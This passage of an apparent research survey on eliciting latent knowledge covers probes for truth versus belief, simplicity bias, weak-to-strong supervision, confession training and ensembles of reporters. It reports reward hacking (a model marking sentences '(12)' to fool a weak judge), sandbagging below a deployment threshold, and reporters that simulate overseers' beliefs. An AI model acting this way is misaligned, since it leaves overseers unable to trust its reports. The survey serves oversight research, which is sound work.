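| Zhu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Linear probe on one attention head | Best in the middle | Accurate in many heads | Over 80% in a few heads, chance in most |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | Probes without labels | 30 of 80 | Poor once prompts state an opinion | Accurate for the stated opinion |
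| *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* | Models for text and images | Linear probe on one attention head | Varies by head | Accurate in heads that also carry belief | Accurate in many heads |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | Language models | Linear probe | Middle for facts, late for arithmetic | Can fall to chance when counting is needed | Not tested |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Sonnet 4.5 and others | Jacobian lens, no labels | Between the first third and the last few | Words for the model's assessments, not scored | Words about a reward model, not scored |

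When researchers supplied correct labels, probes usually decoded truth at least as easily as belief. Probes trained without labels often picked up a stated opinion instead of the truth. Training a reporter falls between these cases, because its labels are correct on easy questions but don't distinguish truth from the overseer's belief. Mallen and colleagues come closest to reproducing this ambiguity, and their probes mostly tracked truth. But the alternative to truth in their experiment was the model's own wrong output, not an overseer's belief.

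### From a probe to a reporter

A successful probe gives only an upper limit on the bits needed to decode a fact, since another probe might need fewer. In the invented example, decoding truth took 300 bits and decoding belief took 200, but choosing a better layer might bring truth down to 150. The difference between the two measurements therefore doesn't establish which takes fewer bits to decode, or which one fine-tuning would select.

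A probe also answers only one kind of question, while a reporter has to answer many. One short pointer into the activations may be enough to find the overseer's predicted answers to all of them. The same would be true of the correct answers if a single direction in the activations marked true statements of every kind, but evidence from counting, arithmetic and changed instructions suggests that such directions are less universal than researchers had hoped.

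The beliefs in these experiments also differ from an overseer's verdict. The story states whether Noor saw the swap and the prompt states what Alice thinks, but nothing in a video states what the overseer will conclude from it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a dataset somewhat closer to the overseer case, in which a user prefers one answer to a science or math question and the model would otherwise give another. But the user states the preference, so a probe could pick it up from the wording. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) checked for this problem by comparing probes that detect when a model is giving in to a user with classifiers that see only the text. The probes did much better on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the text classifiers did better on Falcon-H1R.

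The hardest problem is finding labels for truth that don't also describe what well-informed people believe. The questions that Mallen and colleagues call hard are the most difficult quarter of each dataset, such as sums with large numbers, but people know the answers to all of them. A probe trained on those answers might be detecting what a competent person would say, and it would still pass every test with a known answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for labeling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. A partial remedy would be to take models trained before the results of certain experiments came out and probe them about the results that surprised experts. This could separate truth from expert opinion, but only on questions where the model had worked out something the experts had missed.

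## Does training select the cheaper way of answering?

Comparing the length or speed of the direct translator and the human simulator predicts what a trained model will do only if training tends to reach the shorter or faster of the solutions that fit the labels. Gradient descent never compares the two, and it may produce a reporter that is neither the shortest nor the fastest.

### A preference for simple functions

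In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) looked for such a tendency in small networks. Each function they studied takes seven bits and returns one. A full list of its outputs is 128 bits long, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They estimated a function's complexity, K, with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which uses repeated patterns to shorten a string.

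They first filled the network's parameters with random numbers 100 million times and recorded which function resulted. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f has an approximate upper limit,

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers perfectly, and picking one at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. Widening the spread of the random starting weights weakens this type of network's bias toward simple functions, and it also significantly increased errors on simple targets.

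Bayes' rule shows how the preference could decide between the reporters. If D and H both fit every label, the labels don't change their relative probabilities:

P(D | labels) / P(H | labels) = P(D) / P(H)

The formula describes random sampling, but Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent reached functions in roughly the same proportions.

These results support description length as a guide to what networks learn, with some reservations. They concern patterns in a function's outputs and don't measure how long a program takes to compute those outputs. Lempel-Ziv compression can also miss a short description. A short program can print the binary digits of pi, for example, but a compressor finds almost no repetition in them. The formula gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function may still be improbable. These networks also started from random weights,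 whereas a reporter usually starts from a predictor that already has elaborate concepts, which changes what is simple to add.

The number of alternatives matters too. Suppose the translator is ten bits shorter than each of 2^20 simulators, which differ from one another only in their answers outside the training data. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, the simulators together are 2^10 times as probable as the translator.

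If the overseer's beliefs are simpler to compute than the facts, a preference for simplicity selects the simulator over a model that reports the truth. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that such a preference improves predictions only when the data come from functions that are simple in a similar sense.

### Why ordinary training puts little pressure on speed

The usual training loss has no term for running time. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, also passes every token through the same layers, whatever it is computing.

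The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps the network can take in one pass, but the loss doesn't penalize using more steps within that limit. Suppose the predictor finishes its work by layer 50 of 80, which leaves 30 layers for the reporter. If translation takes ten consecutive steps and simulation takes 25, both fit, and the difference doesn't affect the loss. If simulation takes 40, the network can't complete it in one pass.

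Training may still discourage long computations indirectly. A transformer can't loop within a single pass, so each further step needs weights in another layer, and a preference for functions that few weights can specify would make longer computations less likely. This pressure would be weaker for work that the network can do at many tokens in parallel, because each layer uses the same weights at every token. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues don't show how strong either effect is.

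Developers can penalize computation when a model reasons in writing. If they subtract 0.001 from the reward for each token, an answer that takes 200 tokens scores 0.3 more than an equally good one that takes 500. This penalty could make models more honest or less honest. The models that Morales and colleagues studied used more tokens when told to lie, but those that Yuan and colleagues studied were more honest when they reasoned first. Neither team trained models with such a penalty. A model could also avoid some of the penalty by doing more of the work in its layers and less in writing.

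### Students with weaker teachers

The most direct evidence on imitation comes from experiments in which one model supervises another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The larger model could copy the small model's mistakes or use the labels to work out the intended task. Copying fits the labels better, so if the larger model corrects the mistakes, it does so even though the training loss favors copying them.

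They measured success by comparing the student with a ceiling, the same large model trained on correct labels:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a stronger vision model. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the stronger model was 64.2% accurate, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The stronger model therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet and the ceiling, or 41.5% of the gap, while a perfect imitator of AlexNet would have recovered none.

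The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident answers, even ones that contradicted the supervisor, raised this to nearly 80%. Students recovered much less on the chatbot task.

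The students did imitate some errors. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions, a student that always gives the true answer agrees with it on 70. A student that agrees on 80 must share at least 10 of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, in every setting and at every model size.

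In Burns and colleagues' experiment, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging for anyone worried that training favors simulation more as models grow. But while models trained on human text have had a lot of practice predicting people, the students had never trained to predict small models, so they may have lacked ready-made features for it. The experiment is therefore closer to the case where a reporter has to build its own simulator than to the case where it can use one the model already has. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference may make their results too optimistic.

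They also warn that many of the tasks had probably appeared, at least indirectly, in the students' training data, in text written by people who knew the answers. The vision experiment avoids this problem because the stronger model was trained on unlabeled images.

Imitation also depends on how long training lasts. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. The students seem to have learned the intended task first and the supervisor's errors later. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory and experiments, and advises against training the student for too long. For one kind of loss, and under certain assumptions, it proves that

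student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

A student that matches its supervisor exactly has no disagreement, and so the formula guarantees it no improvement.

### Making the supervisor easier to imitate

Burns and colleagues then varied how easily the student could predict the supervisor's errors. They trained linear probes on a model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor probe could use only some of the activations, while the student probe could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, including the errors. For comparison, they made other labels with the same accuracy as the supervisor's by flipping correct labels at random.

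| Supervisor's errors | Can the student predict them? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of a probe that reads fewer activations | Yes | The student copies many of them and hardly improves on the supervisor |
| Random flips | No | The student is much more accurate than its labels |
| Mistakes of a smaller probe, plus random flips | Only the probe's mistakes | The student does about as well as the smaller probe did before the flips |

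In the mixed case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. A reporter trained on an overseer's labels could do the same.

Language models showed a similar pattern. The researchers created several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. When all the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned to copy them much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. The confidence term sometimes helped even when errors were easy to imitate.

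These results suggest that how easy the overseer is to predict affects what training selects. They don't show which reporter training would select if all the labels were correct, because label errors rewarded imitation in each of these experiments.

Another set of experiments avoided these errors by training models only on correct answers to easy questions. On chess puzzles, the models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Large models did better on language tasks, where training on easy examples often gave good results on questions of all difficulties. The chess result shows that correct labels on easy questions may fail to bring out a model's ability on hard ones. It doesn't show that the models were simulating weak players, since the labels contained no weak player's mistakes.

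### Limiting what the student can learn

Some methods Burns and colleagues tried resemble a penalty on description length. One was LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns a compact adjustment to each layer. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 adjustment has 65,536 numbers to learn instead of about 16.8 million. Burns and colleagues found no improvement from LoRA at any rank they tried. Training only a linear probe on the student's activations also gave results broadly similar to full fine-tuning.

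These are weak tests of whether a length penalty favors honesty, because the students were already bad at imitating their supervisors and there was less imitation to prevent. Burns and colleagues suggest that regularization could matter more when a student can fit the weak labels well.

Early stopping worked better. Christiano and colleagues list it among the regularizers that might act as a complexity penalty, since it leaves the model less time to learn complicated details. Stopping at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels. The gain was ten points smaller when the moment was chosen with the supervisor's labels, the only ones developers would have when nobody knows the answers.

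Training a student model on flawed labels can make the correct answers easier for a linear probe to extract, even if the model's own answers remain partly wrong. On some of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy.

None of these methods penalized running time, and every student ran through all its layers. Testing a speed penalty in the same way would require students that can stop early and a way to control separately how long translation and simulation take.

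### Rewarding a model for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof of concept for a training method that relies on honesty being easy. After a model completes a task, it writes a second output, a confession, that lists what it was supposed to do and whether it did so. Developers reward the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the task.

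A second judge could be as easy to fool as the first. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is nevertheless "the path of least resistance". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating earns more on the task. In the confession, a lie might still fool the judge half the time, but the model can show exactly how it cheated. Honesty earns more whenever

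P(judge accepts the honest confession) > P(judge accepts the lie)

Barak and colleagues expect the left-hand side to be larger because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

In one experiment, a deliberately weak judge scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting broken rules in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

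Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, on tests unlike the training tasks. Training made models that had misbehaved more likely to name the misbehavior as the reason they had failed, instead of saying they were unsure. It made little difference when models hadn't misbehaved, because most of those confessions were already correct.

Results varied between tests and appeared to get worse on one. In that test, a model had read that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to give wrong answers on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it wanted to stay below the threshold. This may be partly because a judge can check an answer more easily than a motive.

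The "easiest" confession here is the one most likely to earn the reward for a given effort, which need not be the one with the shortest description or the least computation. The argument also depends on the judge being able to confirm the truth once someone points it out. Suppose a perfect video of the vault leads the judge to accept "the diamond is safe" 90% of the time, but the judge accepts a true account only 30% of the time because the theft relied on physics nobody understands. Training would then favor the false report, and a human simulator predicts this kind of verdict.

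Confessing is also easier than reporting on the vault, because a model that cheats on purpose can describe what it did, whereas a reporter has to describe events in the world. Barak and colleagues found that models confessed less reliably when they had broken a rule through confusion than when they had broken it intentionally.

In many cases, a monitor looking for signs of what had influenced a model did worse with the model's confession than with its chain of thought (its written reasoning), though in some cases it did better. The tests often measured the influence of a hint, which a confession about broken rules isn't designed to reveal. Confessions could still be useful if future models' reasoning becomes hard to read, and they worked for models that wrote no reasoning. But a model might answer every question honestly and leave out a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

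### Training many reporters

Christiano and colleagues recommend using an ensemble, or group, of reporters rather than relying on a single penalty. They would reject a plan if even one of them reported tampering. Some reporters would have the penalty on late variables, and others would combine the specificity penalty with penalties on length and speed. Developers would also vary the architecture and the training algorithm.

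They would also vary the data. Some reporters would train on very cautious labels, and others on cases chosen to be as hard as possible for a simulator, where people are more likely to make mistakes. If the harder cases accidentally favored simulation, the other reporters might still report a problem.

Suppose each method has a 20% chance of producing an honest reporter, independently of the others. With 20 methods, the chance that at least one reporter is honest is

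1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 98.8%

In practice, failures would be correlated. If translation takes far more bits and time than simulation, penalties on length and speed will both fail, and adding more versions of them won't help much.

False alarms also accumulate. If each of the 20 reporters independently objects to 1% of safe plans, developers will reject about 18% of safe plans. And even if only one harmful plan in a million gets past every reporter, an AI that searches through a billion harmful plans will find about a thousand that do.

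Christiano and colleagues think these methods could plausibly work in practice on straightforward cases, including ontology mismatches. They think the methods would almost certainly fail for models large enough to contain their own optimizers. If they had more time, they would train reporters on weaker labels and test them against overseers whose judgements they had never seen, to find out where each method works. Without an ensemble, they would probably recommend a much more conservative approach.
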